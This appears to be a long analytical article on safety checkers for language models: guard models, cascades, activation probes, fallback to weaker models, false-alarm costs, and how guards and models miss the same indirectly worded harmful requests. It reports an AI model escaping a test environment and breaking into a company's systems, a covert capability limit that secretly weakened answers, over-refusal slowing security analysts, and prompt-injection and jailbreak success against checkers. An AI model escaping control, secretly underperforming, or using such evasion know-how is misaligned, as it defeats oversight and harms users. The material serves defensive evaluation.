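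The price of $14 per million answer checks with Ministral is probably too low. It is half the price of checking requests, although answers are longer, and Waibl and colleagues don't explain why. At Ministral's list price of 10 cents per million tokens, $14 pays for 140 tokens per check. Judging by GPT-5.2's bill for the same answers, each check uses around 500 tokens, which would cost about $50 per million checks with Ministral.

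Another comment on the post by Mariaccia and colleagues warned that a model that monitors itself needs roughly twice the computation. The added cost can be much smaller, because checking is mostly reading, and providers charge less for reading than for writing. At GPT-5.2's list prices, writing a million 500-token answers costs $7,000, and having GPT-5.2 check them costs another $950, or about 14% more. In their reply, Mariaccia and colleagues suggested using a smaller model from the same developer, such as Claude Sonnet to monitor Claude Opus, and guessed, without having tested it, that this would add about 10%.

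### What the comparison leaves out

BELLS-O contains only single requests and single answers, so it doesn't cover attacks that develop over several messages. Waibl and colleagues wrote or collected the jailbreaks in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt either. They also left out borderline content, agents' actions and real user traffic. They repeated most of the content tests five times and found almost no variation between runs, but they ran the jailbreak tests only once and assumed that those results are equally stable.

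Waibl and colleagues did not send the prompts to a main model, so their results don't show how many harmful answers a checker would prevent. The newest general model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 are missing.

Some checkers also failed to give a verdict. The smaller gpt-oss model, with 20 billion weights, returned no usable label for about 20% of the requests in the content test, mostly because it refused to respond. Waibl and colleagues excluded these cases from the model's detection rate, but the operator of a working system has to decide how to handle them. With hosted models, the provider's own filter may block a prompt before the model labels it. Waibl and colleagues counted these blocks as flags, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on jailbreaks from 3.5% to 14.4%.

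Hosted checkers can also change without notice. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3% between two runs about six months apart, most likely because of an update. GPT-5.2's detection rate on requests fell by 4.3 points, although the researchers had specified the same version of the model. They could not identify the reason.

### Which checker suits which job

For a chat service with many millions of messages a month, a guard model on the operator's own hardware is the best starting point. It matches the leading general models at detecting plain misuse, and it costs little and adds only a short delay when there is enough traffic to fill small batches. It also stays the same until the operator changes it. The operator should test it on jailbreaks first, because BELLS-O doesn't cover this setup against jailbreaks. A general model can then recheck what the guard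 model flags.

An agent that works in a fast loop needs an even quicker checker, because the delay recurs at every step. Over 50 steps with a check at each, GPT-5.2 would add nearly a minute (1.12 seconds per check) and Qwen3Guard would add 6.5 seconds (0.13 seconds per check). Newer guard models are faster still. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 57 milliseconds per check, or about three seconds for 50 checks, for a guard model with 8 billion weights. An earlier model of the same size that writes out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds per check and was slightly less accurate on requests. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports 26 milliseconds per check, or just over one second for 50, for a small classifier that came within 1.7 points of the best average accuracy score on requests.

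An agent that reads web pages or email also needs a check for prompt injections. PIGuard is a good candidate because it raised few false alarms on the two injection collections and took about 0.03 seconds on short texts. Its delay rose to 1.1 seconds on a collection of long prompts, so the operator should time it on documents of realistic length.

In an overnight review, nobody is waiting for the result, so a general model's delay doesn't matter. The operator can also use a longer prompt and let the model reason before it decides, which the main comparison did not include. If people have to read whatever the checker flags, GPT-5-mini may be a better choice than GPT-5.2. On the jailbreak tests, it raised about half as many false alarms and cost a tenth as much, though it missed 18.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 9.5% for GPT-5.2.

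## What happens to a flagged request, and what false alarms cost

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag. The scaffold can send the request to a more careful checker, refuse it, pass it to a weaker model (fallback), or answer it and log the conversation for review. Many systems combine these responses.

| Response to a flag | What someone with a harmful request gets | What a false alarm costs a benign user |
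|---|---|---|
| Second look | Depends on the second checker | A short delay |
| Refusal | No answer | The whole answer |
| Fallback | A weaker model's answer | The difference in quality between the two models |
| Logging for review | The full answer, and perhaps a closed account later | Some privacy |

### A second look

In a cascade, a cheap checker reads everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive one. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two checkers per item, and $f$ is the share of items that the first passes on, the average cost per item is

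$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f \times c_2$$

If the first checker costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of items, the average cost is 0.43 × $c_2$, which is 57% less than sending everything to the second checker. The first checker accounts for 77% of that cost, so the best way to save more is to make it cheaper. Halving $c_1$ would lower the average cost to 0.27 × $c_2$, while halving $f$ would lower it only to 0.38 × $c_2$.

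The first checker can raise many false alarms because its flags only trigger another check. In the earlier base-rate example, 1,000 of the million requests are harmful. A first checker that flags 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones sends 990 harmful and 99,900 benign requests to the second checker. If the second checker has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate on these, it stops about 940 harmful requests and 999 benign ones. Used alone on all the traffic, it would stop 950 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones.

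That calculation probably underestimates false alarms. The benign requests that reach the second checker are the ones the first flagged as suspicious, so the second will probably flag more than 1% of them. If both checkers make the same mistakes, the cascade saves money but hardly reduces false alarms. The cascade also can't catch misuse that the first checker misses, so operators set that checker's threshold low.

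### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade developed at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's previous system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers could get past it with a request and an answer that each looked harmless alone.

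Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in the context of that request, one batch of tokens at a time, while the main model is writing. This took 50% more computation than the previous system because a larger classifier had to read the answers.

They then tried two cheaper designs. The table compares all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons.

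| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, as in the example above, the first classifier needed about a third as much computation as the second for the same traffic and passed on about 10% of it. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from newer, more efficient software, since the updated second classifier would have cut computation threefold by itself. Cascading itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the formula's prediction of 2.3.

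The final design replaces the first classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The main model calculates these anyway, so the probe only has to weight them and add them up:

$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The system averages this score over recent tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

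With $c_1$ close to zero, the cascade needs roughly $f \times c_2$ of computation. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055 × $c_2$, an eighth of the computation the first cascade needed. This matches the reported reduction. The new system used about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Anthropic's original system had added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If that figure also holds for the previous system in the table, the new one adds less than 1%.

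The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the original system, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073%, and against that figure the improvement is modest. The first cascade refused slightly fewer requests than the final system. The rate includes any real misuse that was refused, so false alarms may have affected less than 0.05% of traffic.

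Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. They found none for the first cascade either, but experts outside the testing programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The counts in the table are too small to rank the last three systems. If the final system were only as secure as the first cascade, there would still be about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The saving in computation is much better established than any gain in security over the other new designs.

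These add-on checkers still require training. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules, and trained the probe to read one particular model's activations. A new main model therefore needs a new probe. An operator who rents a model usually can't use a probe, because they can't access the activations.

### Refusing the request

If the final checker still flags a request, the simplest response is to refuse it. This gives an attacker nothing, but a false alarm deprives a benign user of the whole answer. Suppose a service receives $N$ benign requests and wrongly flags a share $F$ of them. If the main model would have completed a share $p$ of the flagged tasks and a substitute completes a share $q$, then

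$$\text{completed tasks lost} = N \times F \times (p - q)$$

Refusal provides no substitute, so $q$ is zero. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the check flags 10,000 of a million benign requests. If the main model completes 60% of tasks, users lose 6,000 completed tasks when those requests are refused. Sending them to a model that completes 45% would reduce the loss to 1,500.

The share of requests that a system wrongly flags can also understate how often users encounter false alarms. If an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of such sessions will include at least one. An interruption late in a long task may also waste the work done before it.

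### Fallback and the release of Claude Fable 5

Fallback works best when the danger comes from the main model's exceptional ability. If an older model can't develop an attack on a well-defended network, letting it answer a question about network attacks adds little risk. Fallback helps much less with content that any model can produce, such as a threatening letter.

Anthropic used fallback on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected security organisations. Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one).

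Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal from Fable. It acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so a biologist could expect frequent fallbacks while many other users saw none.

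Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens in its apps:

1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, web results and stored memories. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a flag.
2. If they flag something, the system runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
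3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, it may trigger another fallback.

Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal by default and have to set up fallback themselves.

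A false alarm can also cost money. Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer, with a credit because Opus can't reuse Fable's cache. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the classifiers, it also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything. It does so only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

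Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests about developing the most advanced language models. It made Fable less effective at this work without telling the user. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic was concerned that the model could help other developers build systems with similar risks and weaker safeguards.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The system card's list of changes records the new behaviour on 11 June, two days after the release. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should not restrict this kind of work at all.

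A hidden limit has the same security benefit as a silent flag, but it makes false alarms worse for legitimate users. A programmer who gets a weakened answer may assume it is the best the model can do, and so have no reason to reword the request, try another model or report a mistake. Researchers who measure the model's abilities may also unknowingly publish wrong results. A visible fallback gives attackers more information, but it lets users correct for the error.

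### The July redeployment

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

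Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to stop that technique, so the figure doesn't indicate how well it would detect others. Anthropic disclosed that the classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure, so outsiders can't compare the increase in false alarms with the improvement in blocking.

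### Security teams' complaint and Anthropic's reply

People who defend computer networks often need the same help as people who attack them. An analyst trying to stop an attack may ask a model to decode malware or explain how an exploit works. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that safeguards built for the general public get in the way of this work. When a model refuses, the analyst has to do the job by hand, and during a live attack the delay helps the attacker.

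Bianco gives an example from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused or say whether an add-on check was responsible. The incident illustrates how a false alarm can slow the response to an emergency, but it isn't evidence against fallback, which might have given the investigators an answer.

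Bianco also argues that attackers avoid this burden by running open-weight models with few restrictions. If so, the benefit of a safeguard on Fable depends on how much more useful Fable would be to an attacker than the models already available. Defenders still bear the burden, because most of them rely on hosted models and can't switch at short notice.

Anthropic says it designed its classifiers to block legitimate work. They flag a range of requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only material in this margin, while clearly harmful material stays blocked. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier release. Anthropic says it expected this to frustrate users, but chose the larger margin so that they could have the model's other abilities sooner.

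This is a good argument for a margin around abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere, but a weaker one for the classifier that Anthropic added in July. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable did in the Amazon report, and Anthropic described the work as routine defence. By its own account, then, blocking this behaviour prevented little harm directly, although it may have helped to persuade the government to lift the controls. It also caused more false alarms for programmers.

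Anthropic also relaxes the restrictions on some Opus and Sonnet models for vetted users doing defensive work, through its Cyber Verification Program, and plans to add Mythos models. Vetting allows more precise decisions than a classifier can make from text alone, but a team has to apply before it needs the help. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready.

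### Narrower safeguards in August and September

After launching Fable 5, Anthropic reduced false alarms by rewriting the rules for what a classifier should flag. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology requests at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it wrote detailed exceptions for benign uses, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Fallbacks for biology fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

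On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. They are a new model rather than Fable 5 with different settings. Anthropic tells Claude Code users in *Made with Fable 5.1* to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity safeguard interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifiers have become at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

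Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a cascade like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity content, and a separate classifier checks whatever the probe passes to it. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at attacking computer systems. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding work than Opus 5, though much less than Fable 5.

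### A 5.1-point cost on one benchmark

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so the difference between their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points, or about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score. When the cybersecurity safeguards were triggered, Opus 4.8 completed the task instead.

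paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to interventions by an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity safeguards. The tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, so these interventions were probably false alarms. The version that users received may cost less. The blog also gives a standard error of about two points for each score, which makes the standard error of the difference about 2.8 if the two runs were independent. The gap is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

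The overall gap isn't enough to work out how often the classifiers intervened, because it also depends on how much worse Opus 4.8 did on the affected tasks. If Opus completed 30 percentage points fewer of them than Fable would have, the classifiers intervened on about 17% of the benchmark. A smaller difference between the models would mean more frequent interventions. The loss would have been larger if flagged requests had been refused instead of passed to Opus, which presumably completed some of the tasks. In Anthropic's results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, tasks did score zero whenever the safeguards intervened.

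These losses also affect some users more than others. People who write low-level code for graphics processors may often get an older model's work at the end of a long task, while anyone whose work never triggers the classifiers gets the full performance of Mythos 5.1.

### When the weaker model is less safe

A weaker model may have less dangerous knowledge but also be easier to manipulate. The Fable 5.1 system card reports a set of prompt-injection tests on coding in which 95% of the valid responses came from Opus 4.8, because classifiers had sent it those requests. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus answered and on none of the 369 that Fable answered. A stronger automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts overall, but on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered.

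In these tests the user has done nothing wrong, but the fallback leaves them with a model that is easier to hijack. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The classifiers determined which requests went to Opus, so the two groups contained different attacks. The attacker had also practised on earlier Claude models, which may have made it better at attacking Opus 4.8. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks, success rates were almost identical, at 0.06% when an earlier model answered and 0.07% when Fable did.

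Anthropic reduces the problem with a further check, in which probes look for injected instructions in tool results before the model acts on them. With these probes switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%. An operator who uses fallback should therefore protect the second model at least as well as the first, and test the whole system instead of the main model alone.

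Fallback can also turn a refusal into an answer. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse in alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. These answers may be less useful to an attacker, since the weaker models may not be able to help as much. A scaffold could avoid much of this by refusing clearly harmful requests and using fallback only for ambiguous ones, but it would need a checker that reliably tells them apart.

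### Logging for review

Logging leaves the answer untouched, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user's work. The flags can come from separate classifiers or from self-assessment.

For this to work, the operator has to keep the conversations, and Anthropic had previously agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. With Fable 5, it began to require 30 days' storage of all traffic, including business customers' data. It said it would use the data only for safety, record every time a person looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. One stated purpose was to find and reduce false positives, since developers can use a log of wrongly flagged requests to see where a classifier needs correction.

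Customers objected to the storage, and Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Fable 5.1. The customer stores the conversations on cloud systems it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work better and should still help a company catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. It offers less protection if the company itself is misusing the model, because the people reviewing the flags may be the ones responsible. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until it was ready.

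## When the check misses the same requests as the model

A flag prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have given a harmful answer. If the model would have refused anyway, the check adds only cost and delay. The most important detection rate is therefore the rate on harmful requests that the model would answer, which can be much lower than the rate on all harmful requests.

### Blocks that change nothing

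After a check on the request, the remaining risk is

$$\text{remaining risk} = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{model answers})$$

Here $P$ stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula for the most a self-check can gain is the same calculation, with one model both answering and checking. Published detection rates cover all the harmful requests in a test set, so they give the second factor only if whether the checker misses a request is unrelated to whether the model answers it.

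Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put the guard model WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent disguised harmful requests in batches of 100. The guard blocked 28 to 30 requests per batch but reduced the number of harmful answers by only 9 to 20, so many of the blocked requests would not have produced a harmful answer anyway. The models themselves made more than half of the refusals, although the whole system's safety would normally be credited to the guard in a results table.

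Alotaibi and Ahmed found a more extreme case when they attacked Llama-2-7b-chat. A probe that read the model's activations blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the probe stopped very few attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The same reasoning is kinder to some weak monitors. In their comparison of monitors with refusals, Mishra and colleagues split the difference in detection into two parts:

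$$\Delta = -\pi\,(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - \pi)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ are the monitor's detection rates on refused and answered prompts. The negative term comes from refused prompts that the monitor misses. In an add-on defence the model still refuses those, so only the positive term remains. In most of the models tested, Latent Guard detected fewer harmful prompts than the model refused, but it would still add some protection if it caught any that the model answered harmfully.

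### Three wordings of the same request

Karne directly measured detection on answered requests. A language model rewrote the 647 harmful requests so that each had a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. Karne gave the rewriting model an example in which the blunt version demands a plan to rob an old lady and get away with it, the direct version asks how to take money from an elderly woman without her realising, and the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour. In a sample of 100, one human annotator judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% of cases, and the other in 100%.

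Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. The guard models, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts, flagged fewer of the direct requests than the blunt ones, and fewer still of the indirect ones.

| Guard model | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests that Gemma answered, flagged | Answered requests missed if failures were unrelated | Answered requests actually missed |
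|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% | 289 | 326 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% | 204 | 252 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% | 156 | 180 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% | 139 | 153 |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from rounded rates. Llama Guard 3 flags 15% of all the indirect requests. If its misses were unrelated to which requests Gemma answers, it would miss 85% of the 340 answered requests, or about 289. It actually misses 96%, or about 326. The remaining risk is 0.526 × 0.96, or about 50% of indirect requests, rather than the 45% expected if the failures were unrelated.

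Indirect wording makes both the model and the guard fail, so comparing only indirect requests hides most of the overlap between their failures. Across all three wordings, Llama Guard 3 flags about 62% of requests. If its misses were unrelated to Gemma's failures, it would miss about 160 of the 423 requests that Gemma answers, but it misses about 380.

An ordinary benchmark could lead an operator to choose the wrong guard. On blunt requests, Llama Guard 3 looks clearly better than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it catches only 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 55%. Public test sets resemble the blunt and direct versions much more than the indirect versions. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were worded indirectly.

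Differences in severity don't seem to fully explain why the guards miss requests that Gemma answers. Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guards on average detected refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Severity could still vary within a category, but human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers as harmful. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. It refused 470 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version of each, and the best guard let 195 of these through.

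The threshold also has a large effect on how many requests a checker misses. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softer. It missed 80 at 5% and 39 at 10%. A threshold that loose could suit the first checker in a cascade, as long as the second doesn't let the same indirect requests through. The choice of ordinary prompts used to set the threshold also has a large effect. When Karne reset the thresholds at 1% using a different set of chat logs, WildGuard's misses rose from 177 to 258.

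### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

According to Karne, this happens because the model and the guards both treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. Gemma's internal harm signal was on average 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer version of those 344 requests, which it answered, than for the blunt version. The standard deviation measures the signal's normal spread on benign prompts. The corresponding signal inside Qwen3Guard fell by 2.1 standard deviations.

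A fall in both signals could have some other cause, so Karne also changed the guard's activations and left the text alone. The average difference between the blunt and indirect versions gives a direction for explicitness:

$$e = \bar{h}_{\text{blunt}} - \bar{h}_{\text{indirect}}$$

Karne calculated $e$ from half of the requests, then added it to Qwen3Guard's activations on the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma answered. A full step is the average distance between a request's indirect and blunt versions.

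| Direction added | Requests flagged after half a step | Requests flagged after a full step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Random direction | 28% | 26% |
| Explicitness | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness, with the guard's harm direction removed | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness, calculated from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |

The last row is the most persuasive evidence. Steering the guard along a direction learned only from harmless chat prompts, reworded in the same way, made it flag nearly everything, so something about bluntness itself pushes the guard towards a verdict of harmful. The row above is weaker evidence, because a model can represent harm in several directions and removing one may leave others in place. Karne steered only one guard, and describes the test as consistent with the explanation rather than proof of it.

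Explicitness is a reasonable clue to intent. Someone who asks how to get away with a robbery has revealed more about their intentions than someone who asks how a character in a story would do it, and many people who ask about a character really are writing stories. But a model trained to refuse and a guard trained to flag have both learned this clue, so the guard helps least with harmful requests that aren't explicit, which are the ones the model is most likely to miss.

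### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Operators often respond to one unreliable checker by adding another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains the principle, called defence in depth: with several protections, an accident normally happens only if all of them fail at once. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, they miss only 1% together. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that see the same input:

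$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' failure rates, $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of those failures, with $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. Even a moderate correlation matters when the failure rates are low, because the product $p_1 p_2$ is so small.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested how often different checks on AI agents miss the same actions, using 560 actions that a check should block. Two language models acting as checkers each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43, whereas unrelated misses would have overlapped on only 1.1%. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated misses.

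A checker's accuracy when used alone was also a poor guide to how much it added to other checkers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three model checkers had missed. Fixed rules are weak outside the areas they target, and these missed 53% on a set of actions from other areas.

Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven monitors: the four guards, two activation probes and Latent Guard. A pair flagged a request if either member did. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. If the two guards' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 79. The pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, compared with 1% for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was set to allow the same rate of false alarms as the pair,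 it missed 116 requests on its own, eight more than the pair.

Limiting the pair to a combined false-alarm rate of 1% removed even that gain, because false alarms from two checkers add up, so each needs a stricter threshold and misses more. The pair then missed 163 requests, compared with 153 for the better guard alone. If the two guards' failures had been unrelated, the pair would still have missed 149 at those thresholds. In this comparison, the false-alarm limit added at least as many misses as the overlap between the guards. Averaging the two guards' scores reduced the misses to 133, but averaging did not beat the best single monitor for any of the other 20 pairs. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests.

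Panels that decide by majority vote run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent voters a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. When nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member. That task is unrelated to misuse, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to only 2.9 independent votes on a safety dataset. Choosing judges from different model families did not remove the shared errors.

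Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether particular kinds of safeguard share weaknesses, but could not show that they do. They attacked Vicuna-7B through each of their seven safeguards separately and recorded which harmful requests got through. The correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier than others to get answered, which accounted for 71% of the association on Vicuna-7B and 34% on the better-defended Llama 2.

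They then attacked combined systems. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. Six safeguards together, without the guard model, let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. An operator who counted only the requests that got past all six in separate tests would have predicted 47%.

All seven safeguards together also refused more benign prompts than expected from testing each one separately. They refused 83 of 100 benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with an expected 60. The model alone refused 8. Some safeguards change the prompt or how the model generates its answer, so a combination can cause refusals that no safeguard causes alone.

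Karne and Yang wrote or collected their test items in advance. An attacker who knows a defence can adapt to it, so layers may fail on the same requests more often in real use than in these two studies.

### Retraining the guard on reworded requests

Training might correct guards that rely too much on explicit wording. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts. "Alarming words" in the table refers to the XSTest prompts.

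| Training data | Answered indirect requests flagged | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Average detection on 24 other harmful test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
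| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing verdicts on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When all the indirectly worded examples in its training data were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings nearly eliminated this problem and kept detection at 89%. But the guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, up from 0.4%. That increase would be noticeable in a programming or medical service, even though the guard flags only about 1% of general chat. The final version halved the increase but detected fewer requests framed as persuasion.

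Karne tried to reduce false alarms with a common remedy, adding 1,350 harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from a benchmark for over-refusal, to the training data in the fourth row of the table. This cut detection of persuasive requests from 36% to 4% and barely reduced the false alarms. Many of the added prompts are indirect questions about sensitive subjects, so the guard learned to discount requests in that style, whether or not they were harmful.

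The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates what an operator would gain, because the same model reworded the training and test requests. Detection on the 24 other test sets rose from 44% to 55%, which is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar requests. The false-alarm rate can also be higher for other guards. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's detection of answered indirect requests from 5% to 90%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. With the final recipe, it flagged 13%.

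### What a check on the answer might catch

All the guards in Karne's study read only the request, and the probes read Gemma's activations before it replied. The study did not test a guard on the finished answer, or a full self-check in which Gemma judges its own answer in words. Its results therefore don't show that every add-on misses the same requests as the model. The strongest guard on the requests Gemma answered was gpt-oss-safeguard, a large model that reasons about a written policy before it decides, so a general-purpose model that reasons first might also do better than the small guards.

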